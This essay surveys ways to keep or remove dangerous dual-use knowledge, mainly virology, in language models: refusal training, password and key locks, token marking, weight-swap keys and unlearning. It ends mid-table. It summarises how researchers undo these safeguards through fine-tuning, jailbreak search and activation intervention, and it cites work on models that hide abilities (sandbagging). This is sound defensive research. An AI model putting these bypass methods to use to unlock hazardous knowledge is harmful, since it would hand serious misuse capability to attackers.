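# Should dangerous knowledge stay inside an AI model or be removed and served from outside?

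## Where dangerous knowledge can be kept and who might try to reach it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text. Some of what they learn is dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Virology is the usual example, since the same understanding of viruses could help someone make a vaccine or a more dangerous pathogen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

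Dangerous knowledge can come from a tiny share of the training text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens of virology, roughly a quarter of one per cent. They consider a developer who wants to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with advanced virology knowledge, and everyone else a model that lacks it but is just as good at everything else. The developer could train one model on all of the text and another without the virology papers, but a leading model costs so much to train that paying for it twice is rarely an option. The number of versions also doubles with each sensitive subject that can be included or left out, so four subjects would require sixteen versions.

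### Weights, training and access

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Most of the weights' values come from pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole body of training text. Nobody decides where a fact about influenza is stored. It ends up spread across weights that also encode grammar and school chemistry, which is why Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, regard a capability as extremely hard to remove once the model has learned it in pretraining.

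Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. In adversarial fine-tuning, an opponent uses the same technique to try to undo a safeguard or teach the model knowledge its developer withheld.

People reach a finished model in one of two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users exchange text with the model through a website or a programming interface. The provider can see and block these exchanges, and can change the model later. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. This allows private use and independent research, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Open-weight models are capable enough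 for this to matter. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

### Places to hold the knowledge

The simplest arrangement, called gating, leaves the knowledge in the weights and makes access to it conditional. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to answer them only when the prompt contains a key or comes from a vetted account. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that refusals guard against dangerous outputs but leave the stored knowledge unchanged.

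A developer may prefer not to keep the dangerous knowledge anywhere. Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject before training. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer shows the chosen knowledge. With either method, the developer can't offer the knowledge to a vetted laboratory without also keeping a second model that still has it.

Two further arrangements are meant to serve both the laboratory and the public. A removable module is a set of weights trained to hold one subject, which the developer can delete from the public's copy of the model and leave in the laboratory's. An external store is a database outside the weights that the model retrieves facts from while it answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model on filtered text and then open a database of dual-use knowledge to trusted users only.

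A provider can add service-side controls to any of these, such as logs, identity checks and classifiers, which are usually smaller models that screen prompts and answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a scheme in which users get answers on a sensitive subject only if their verified credentials match its category. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed serving an unlearned model to ordinary users and the unrestricted one to approved virologists and security professionals. They acknowledged that the provider must then verify who its customers are and what they intend. All these controls require users to reach the model through a provider instead of running the weights themselves.

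### Four adversaries

How well an arrangement holds depends on what the person attacking it has in hand.

The prompt-only user has only an account, but can phrase a request in any way, try again after a refusal, and look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. In tests cited by the International AI Safety Report, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The same attacker gains much less from a model that never had the knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes the intuition that a model which does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

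Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training without releasing the weights. A malicious customer can try to train refusals away or put missing knowledge back. But the provider can inspect the examples, and Li and colleagues point out that it can also apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before it serves the model.

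Once a model's weights are released, no provider controls what people do with their downloaded copies. They can remove the classifier that came with the model, manipulate the model's internal signals directly, and fine-tune for as long as their money and data last. The amount of work needed to undo a safeguard when one holds the weights is called tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier attempts to make open-weight models tamper-resistant consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights). Some safeguards can fail even without an attacker. In the team's own experiments, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

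Someone who steals a model's weights can do anything with them that a downloader can do with public weights, and the stolen copy may contain more dangerous knowledge. A provider may leave a virology module out of the public version but keep it in a version that a laboratory uses, and a thief who copies that version from the provider's computers gets the module too. A thief could also take a complete model that a developer keeps beside an unlearned one. If the knowledge is in an external store on separate machines, getting it would at least require a second theft. With filtering, the thief gets nothing more than a downloader does, as long as the developer never trained an unfiltered version.

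### How researchers measure removal

Every removal method needs a forget domain, the subject it tries to remove, and a retain domain, everything it tries to keep. Rathi and Radford made medicine the forget domain and put biology in the retain domain. They chose medicine because the models they could train were too small to show any real dangerous capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used models that read protein sequences instead of text, so the line fell between viral and non-viral proteins, a clearer division than ordinary language usually allows.

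The most common test for biology is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. They are harmless stand-ins that cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on how to build a biological weapon would itself help people build one. Li and colleagues set aside 122 questions as too sensitive to publish, and later used them to check the stand-ins. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable support for the stand-ins, though it rests on two models and one unlearning method.

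In a typical result, Zephyr-7B, one of the two models, scored 65.5 per cent on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.3 per cent after, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The MMLU average hides the loss of much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which a student might reasonably want.

WMDP-Bio has known weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any biology. They used two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, and the other has the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the others. The test has also shrunk from 1,520 biology questions in its first version to roughly 1,200 in the set that EleutherAI describes, so scores from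 different papers may not be based on the same questions. More fundamentally, it tests factual knowledge and leaves out laboratory images, tool use and planning long tasks. Li and colleagues accept that a high score does not make a model dangerous, but they take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse.

That last inference is shakier, because a model that has the knowledge but fails to show it will also score near 25 per cent. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that WMDP measures suppression. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. This standard is much stricter than the common usage, which covers any change to a trained model's weights that stops it showing the knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained simple detectors on the model's internal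 signals and found little trace of the knowledge. But they report that their method does not prevent someone with the weights from teaching the knowledge back to the model.

A better test is to try to restore the knowledge and record the effort it takes. Maiwald and colleagues count performance as recovered when the filtered model does as well as an unfiltered model of the same size on the same measure. Researchers measure the effort in fine-tuning steps, tokens of training text, or dollars of computer time. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, and Maiwald and colleagues price one such run at about $50. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models were still noticeably behind the unfiltered one at the end of the fine-tuning. The $50 also doesn't cover collecting suitable papers or learning how to fine-tune a model,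 which some people will find harder than paying for the computer time.

The size of the attack matters when comparing results, and a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless it states how many tokens the attacker used. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and say that this represents a limited adversary.

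Effective compute instead measures how much learning the removal has cancelled. It is the training compute (the amount of calculation) that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same performance. Suppose a developer uses 7,000 units of compute to train a model that never learned from medical text, and it predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1 unit. Its effective compute on medicine is 1 unit, a slowdown of 7,000 times. Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of this size in their largest models when they removed individual medical tokens. When they removed whole documents, the slowdown was about 30 times, which would give the model in this example an effective compute of about 233 units.

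Roland and colleagues use a related figure, the compute ratio, which measures how far through its training an ordinary model was when it performed as well as the model being tested. A ratio of 0.5 means halfway. In an early experiment on children's stories, they deleted the module for stories about deadlines, and the ratio on such stories was still 0.61, presumably because predicting a story mostly requires ordinary English. A ratio can't simply be converted into a slowdown, because the two figures use different baselines. Both are also relative measures. Roland and colleagues caution that in absolute terms their bigger models remain better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones, even though the bigger models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

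### Facts, skills and reasoning

These measures suit factual knowledge, such as which mutation has which effect, better than they suit skills. Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software requires some facts, but mostly it requires the ability to read code, form a guess and test it. A model may learn that ability from material that nobody would think to filter.

Even single facts are hard to isolate, because other facts imply them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that seemed to have lost the fact that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model had retained the facts that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, which together imply the missing one. Yoon and colleagues extend the concern from facts to what they call derived capabilities. In their example, a model learns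 from a set of worked mathematical solutions that it later has to unlearn. It may then fail on every problem in the set but still solve other hard problems with the methods it learned there. Testing it only on the original problems would therefore suggest that the unlearning had worked.

Skill at attacking software may be hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, on security-related tasks. Its ability to attack software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) guesses instead that the jump came from serious reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) aimed at the skill. If that guess is right, a developer could avoid much of the skill by leaving that training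 out. But if the skill came from general training, there is no separate body of text or training to remove, and a developer who removed the skill would also lose a good deal of the model's ordinary programming ability. Roland and colleagues concede that when capabilities overlap this much, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

Virology probably depends more on facts that nobody can deduce from general principles, which makes it a better candidate for removal. But a model trained without those facts can still use them when they are supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This leaves open whether a capable enough model could work out the rest for itself. One reply, in the online discussion *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*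 (GRAM is Roland and colleagues' module method), is that removal is still worthwhile because the model would need compute to take in perhaps millions of tokens of virology to make up the loss. How much protection this gives must depend on how well the model reasons. The evidence on this is thin, because the filtered language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and reason far less well than the models whose release is now in question.

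## Keeping the knowledge in the model and training it to refuse or to ask for a key

Nearly every commercial chatbot refuses requests for dangerous knowledge. The developer needs only one model and can later allow more or less. Some researchers have added a key that lets the same model answer requests from a vetted laboratory. Both methods leave the knowledge in the weights, so their security depends heavily on whether an attacker has the weights.

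### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training comes after pretraining, when the model can already answer the questions its developer wants it to decline. The developer collects such questions, pairs each with a refusal and a detailed reply, and labels the refusal as preferred. The developer also adds ordinary questions with the labels reversed, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Training then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely.

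Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, set out the arithmetic for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of this kind. Leaving out a term that cancels, DPO gives an answer y to a question x the reward

r(x, y) = β log [ f(y | x) / f_ref(y | x) ]

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, f_ref(y | x) is the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The quantity that training reduces is

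loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two rewards grows.

The formula compares the likelihood of two answers to one question and does not measure what the model knows. A model can widen the gap between the two likelihoods by learning to recognise a type of question and open its reply with an apology, so training is unlikely to change the weights that encode virology much.

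For the same reason, someone who holds the weights can undo refusals with little work. Further fine-tuning only has to reverse a shift in behaviour, which takes far less data than teaching a model virology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the work onerous.

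Fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets can also weaken its refusals by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They add that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But if one of those actors shares a fine-tuned copy, others can download it and need only the hardware to run it.

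A developer who plans to release weights therefore learns little from testing whether the model refuses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a more useful test. Before releasing the larger of the two models, the company adversarially fine-tuned versions of it for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity, then measured what they could do. It concluded that even these versions did not reach the High level in its safety policy. This result supported the release because it showed what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. If the altered versions had reached that level, the released model's refusals would not have addressed the risk.

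### Passwords in the prompt

Ordinary refusal training treats a virologist and a would-be attacker alike. A password in the prompt seems like an easy way to tell them apart. The best evidence on how well such passwords hold comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid models' abilities behind a password to test whether safety testers could find hidden abilities.

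They trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when it wasn't given the password. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

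The locks held under normal use, but fine-tuning without the password could undo them. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good worked example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using no good examples and only marking the model's attempts as right or wrong. This often worked, but it did poorly on mathematics because the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution that there was little to reward.

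A few examples are enough because they don't have to teach the ability. The model can already write good code and has learned a rule about when to do so, and fine-tuning changes that rule. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, building the lock in from the start of training meant that removing it took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

These results may not generalise to every hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) recovered hidden abilities through training, but cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for reasons of their own. That is a problem for safety testers. It doesn't help a developer who wants to use a password as a safeguard, because that developer would be building the kind of model that may be easier to unlock.

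*SudoLM* proposed using a password as a safeguard. Liu and colleagues had in mind users such as licensed doctors, who are qualified to handle information that a general refusal policy would deny them. Their key is a string of ten random tokens that goes into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer a detailed reply to a medical question when the key was present and a refusal to the same question when it was absent.

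This worked well against people who simply lacked the key. A version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 separated the cases with 99.7 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same medical data without a lock. Its general knowledge score on MMLU fell from 65.2 to 63.9. Liu and colleagues also locked facts about invented authors, with similar success, so the method can cover a chosen set of facts as well as a whole subject.

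Liu and colleagues tested robustness only by guessing. They tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. With the 32,000-token vocabulary of Llama 2, another of their base models, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token keys, so nobody will find the right one by chance. But an attacker with the weights doesn't need to guess. Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and the results on password-locked models suggest that it would unlock the knowledge without the key. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) recovered locked abilities by intervening inside a running model, and the result hardly depended on the password's exact content. This is another sign that these passwords are unlike cryptographic keys. The password is a cue that the model has learned to react to, and the hidden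 knowledge is not encrypted.

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) states this limit more explicitly. Either the user's prompt or the provider's software supplies the key, and the paper calls the result access control rather than cryptographic secrecy. It assumes that the attacker can send any prompt but doesn't control the secrets on the provider's server. That assumption is reasonable for a hosted model, but it rules out releasing the weights.

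### A mark that the provider withholds

For a hosted model, the more pressing problem with refusals is often that they spread to harmless questions. A model that learns to refuse questions about enhancing viruses may also refuse a student's questions about vaccines, because the two topics share most of their vocabulary. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, try to prevent this with Token Inoculation. They add a special token to the model's vocabulary and use it to mark hazardous material in training. The finished model produces hazardous answers only after that token, which the provider never inserts for the public.

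In the first of the method's two stages, the model continues its pretraining on 5,000 biology documents and 10,000 general ones, with the mark in front of each sentence that a scoring program classes as hazardous. The program compares each sentence with two groups, one picked out by terms for laboratory manipulation of organisms and the other by clinical and public-health terms. It marks a sentence that resembles the first group more than the second by a large enough margin. At the chosen threshold, it marked about 40 per cent of the sentences in the biology documents. The filter is crude. In one document, it marked a textbook immunology sentence about which immune cells control Epstein–Barr virus.

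In the second stage, Lee and colleagues fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, each with the mark directly before its answer. For 500 of these questions, they add a second version with no mark and a refusal in place of the answer. The training set also includes about 7,000 ordinary examples. They leave the mark out when computing the model's errors, so the model never learns to produce it on its own.

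The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The comparison included plain refusal training and RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. The plain refusal training used the same ordinary examples and refusals but no marked answers. The MMLU figure below averages biology, virology and the non-science subjects.

| Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU average (%) |
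|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 44.9 |

Token Inoculation lowered general performance by 5.5 points, while plain refusal training lowered it by nearly 32. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the model given plain refusal training refused 97 and the inoculated model refused 33. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the marked answers, arguing that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the content it is meant to withhold. The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears in the table, because the results of plain refusal training varied widely between runs. Token Inoculation did only slightly better than RMU on both measures.

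Results also varied between models. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, the general score rose slightly, from 73.2 to 74.1. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it dropped from 71.9 to 56.2, and WMDP-Bio fell only to 30.2. Token Inoculation had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in every case among the methods the team compared, but the loss of nearly 16 points on Llama 3.1 is a significant drawback for a developer.

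A WMDP-Bio score of 17.9 is lower than the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing because refusals count as wrong answers, so the score doesn't measure how much the model still knows. When Lee and colleagues inserted the mark at the start of the model's reply, it scored 80.4 and refused nothing, so all the knowledge was still there, as intended. A provider could presumably insert the mark for a vetted laboratory and serve both groups from one model.

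The team also removed the answer options and had the model write its own replies, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. With Token Inoculation, the model refused 88 per cent of the hazardous questions. Three other language models judged whether each reply contained details that someone could act on, and at least one judge found such details in 6.9 per cent of the replies. The figure was 13.8 per cent for RMU, which rarely refuses and mostly gives wrong answers that can still include usable detail. Plain refusal training was the safest of the three on this measure, at 3.5 per cent, but it again refused many ordinary virology questions, 48 per cent in this test. Token Inoculation refused 30 per cent of them, which a virology student would still find very frustrating.

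A user who learns what the mark looks like gains nothing by typing it. In the multiple-choice test, typing it slightly raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions, from 86.3 to 88.8 per cent. The mark works at the beginning of the model's reply, where only the provider's software can write. But someone who has the weights runs that software themselves, so they can write there too. Lee and colleagues say that their protection covers only hosted models with closed weights, and that an open-weight release would need further defences that act on the weights.

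### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, propose a key meant to keep working after a model is released. The key is a secret list of swaps, never included in a prompt, that an authorised user applies to rearrange about 5 per cent of the model's parameters. The swaps exchange small units between layers of the network. These units are either single neurons or attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text. Everyone downloads the same file, which runs as a public model unless the user applies the swaps, which turn it into a private model with more knowledge. The team calls the result a Tiered Language Model.

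A developer can't add such a key to a finished model, because the layers depend on each unit being in its place. When the team randomly swapped 5 per cent of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 50.8. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements together from the start.

Pretraining uses the same public text for the public and the keyed arrangement. Errors made by the keyed arrangement adjust all of the weights, while errors made by the public arrangement adjust only the 95 per cent that the key leaves in place. Since the public arrangement's errors never adjust the 5 per cent that the key moves, the public model learns to rely on the other weights. This matters in the next stage, when the movable weights change.

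The developer then freezes the 95 per cent, applies the key, and trains the movable weights on the private material. Since those weights are also part of the public model, in their original positions, changing them could disturb it. The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = L_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

L_private is the keyed model's error in predicting the private text. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have moved since the end of pretraining. The constant β, which El Feghali and colleagues set to 0.1, weights this term. A larger β protects the public model better but limits how much the keyed model can learn.

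They trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text and used harmless skills in place of dangerous ones. The larger model was taught Spanish from 4 billion tokens. Its predictions of Spanish text improved steadily with the key, while the public model got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. In a separate experiment, the larger model learned to follow instructions. Its win rate on a standard test rose from about 50 per cent to above 85 per cent with the key, compared with about 15 per cent without it. The smaller model memorised biographies of 400 invented people, and recalled every fact with the key and none without it. They also gave one small model three keys in ascending order, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and it kept the earlier languages as it learned each new one.

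The extra computation is modest. Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation, but in the smaller model the keyed arrangement did nearly as well when it was trained only at every twentieth step, which adds about 5 per cent. The public model also needed about 6 per cent more steps to match an ordinary model. Together these figures suggest that training a public model of the same quality would take roughly 11 per cent more computation, if they hold for models hundreds of times larger.

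Another drawback is that both arrangements train the public model on the public text, so it learns any virology that text contains. This problem did not appear in the experiments because they treated Spanish as private and the pretraining text was English. A developer who wanted to lock up virology would first have to filter it out of the pretraining data, and whatever the filter missed would be available without a key.

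El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock against three kinds of attack, all using the biographies. In the first, the attacker has the released weights and half of the private data but not the key. They fine-tuned the public model on 200 of the biographies and asked about the other 200. It recalled nothing about those, even after 100 passes through the training data. This is encouraging, and they contrast it with password-locked models, which fine-tuning on a few examples can unlock. The two results are not quite comparable, because Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked general skills, whereas one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. The new test also included no password-locked model. Nobody has yet shown that a skill hidden behind the swaps would stay hidden after fine-tuning on examples of it.

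In the same test, the public model learned the 200 biographies it was given about as fast as an ordinary model did. The lock may prevent an attacker from extracting what the developer put in, but no key can stop the attacker from teaching the model the same material from another source. At best, the public model is as hard to misuse as one that never saw the private data.

Another test gave the attacker a random portion of the key's correct swaps. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90 per cent of them, and then rose steeply. The team also found that the weights partly reveal which parameters the key moves, because many of the movable neurons end up with unusually small values. A simple detector that was given the number of units to look for reached an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) of about 54 per cent. It could not identify which units to swap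 with which, and the number of possible pairings is enormous.

A determined attacker would use a cleverer search than guessing, which looks hopeless given these results. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a structured search for the swaps or an analysis of the model's internal activity, and that they have no cryptographic proof of security. Users can rely on ordinary encryption because experts have tried and failed to break it for decades, but this scheme dates from June 2026 and its inventors ran all its known tests. The evidence falls well short of supporting the title's claim of open weights "without risks".

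### If the key leaks

Even an unbreakable key protects nothing once it is public, and keys that many people hold tend to leak. How much harm a leak does depends on who has the weights.

When a model with a scheme like *SudoLM* is hosted, someone who learns the key can use it only through the provider, who can block the account or strip the key from incoming prompts. Replacing the key is harder, because the model learned that particular string in training and would need more training to learn a new one. Liu and colleagues list the single fixed key as a limitation. The provider can avoid much of this problem by never giving customers the key. Its software can check who is asking and then add the key, or the mark in Token Inoculation, to the prompt. The protection against outsiders then comes mainly from the account check, and the key just passes the result to the model.

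That response isn't possible with released weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer of a Tiered Language Model can publish new weights with a new key, but the old key still unlocks every existing copy of the old weights. Using the old key also requires no skill in training models. In the team's measurements, applying the swaps to a 30-billion-parameter model took about 41 milliseconds.

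El Feghali and colleagues count the key's small size as an advantage, but it also makes the key easier to leak. They estimate that the key to a model with 100 billion parameters could fit into about 266 kilobytes, small enough to e-mail. An equivalent add-on set of weights would take up 1.9 gigabytes. The unlocked model can leak too, since an authorised laboratory that has applied the key holds a complete version that a careless or dishonest employee could copy.

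Using several keys on one model would prevent some of the damage from a leaked key, since a key to the lowest tier doesn't open the tiers above it. But a user cleared for the top tier holds every key. All laboratories in a tier share the same key (the same list of swaps), so a leaked copy doesn't show which laboratory it came from. The developer also can't withdraw one laboratory's access without issuing a new model to all the others. In the current design, giving each laboratory its own key would require a separate block of parameters for each, with the private knowledge trained into every block.

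## Unlearning: removing knowledge after training

Refusals and keys deliberately leave the knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it through brief fine-tuning, without retraining the model from scratch. Ideally, the resulting model would behave like one retrained without the unwanted text, which is the strict standard Yoon and colleagues favour. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that developers of these models can rarely check this, because retraining one for comparison is generally infeasible.

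When Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark in 2024, they said that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", but later tests have mostly contradicted this. In their own test, an automated search for jailbreaks got past the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

### How the methods work

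The best-known method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Each layer of a model turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text and leaves the others unchanged.

The developer first chooses one layer and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Training then uses two kinds of text: papers from the forget domain, and ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sets out the two parts of the loss, which add up to

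loss = ‖ a_new(forget text) − c·u ‖² + α ‖ a_new(retain text) − a_old(retain text) ‖²

Here a_new is the activations of the model being trained, and a_old is those of the frozen copy. The first part shrinks as the activations for hazardous text approach c·u, a long vector in the random direction. The second part grows if the activations for ordinary text move away from their original values. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

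Later layers then receive noise instead of a usable representation of the question. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

The method takes little compute. Li and colleagues found with their first version, called CUT, that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it, even in a model with 34 billion parameters. (CUT pushed activations from those of an "expert" towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction.) But whatever the other layers store about viruses stays unchanged. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as the retain text because text closer to the forget domain tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. That choice helps explain why the model lost so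 much introductory virology.

Gradient ascent is simpler. Ordinary training makes a text more likely, and gradient ascent reverses the sign of the loss to make it less likely. Developers usually add a term that preserves performance on retain text:

loss = −L_forget + α L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors in predicting the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained. L_forget can grow without limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after it stops giving the unwanted answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable method based on DPO, the refusal-training method that compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. NPO uses only rejected answers and lowers their likelihood relative to a frozen copy of the model.

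Researchers still propose new methods and judge them mainly by test scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that beats RMU on two models, with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that such methods treat a model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows.

### Removed or only hidden?

In autumn 2024, two teams tested that assumption. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of removal. If a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and unlearning removes that fact, the final weights should look no different than if the model had originally learned 1949.

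Nobody can directly measure whether facts survive unlearning in a model's weights, so researchers designed a test using facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining can't teach the model the facts in the test, so if the model scores well above chance, those facts must have survived in the weights.

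They applied this test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, or training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, accuracy recovered to at least 88 per cent of the original model's score after the same retraining. Retraining still brought back most of the unwanted facts when RMU was made so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25 per cent.

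Deeb and Roger got different results for invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35 per cent for gradient ascent and wrong-answer training, though still high for RMU. Unlearning studies that use invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method would work on virology learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't prove a fact is gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

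Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning was harder to undo than refusal training. They treated Zephyr-7B with two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and separately with DPO, used here as refusal training. Each treatment cut the model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.4 per cent to below 30. Fine-tuning on only ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised the scores to 61.6 for RMU, 57.0 for DPO and 52.7 for NPO. The team also raised the RMU model's score to 64.7 by intervening in its activations, without changing any weights. RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in both tests. NPO was harder to undo than RMU, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

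These results also weaken some of the early evidence for removal, including the findings from the detectors Li and colleagues used to look for leftover knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also found little when they tried to read answers from RMU's intermediate layers, yet ten unrelated examples were enough to bring the knowledge back. Their modified version of the automated jailbreak search, which had previously produced only gibberish, raised RMU's score to 53.9. That search required access to the weights, which users of a hosted model don't have.

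Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tried eleven attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks used only prompts, and six tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives the WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods, along with MMLU and MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. Circuit breaking scrambles harmful processing, and TAR's developers designed it to withstand fine-tuning.

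| Llama 3 8B | WMDP-Bio (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
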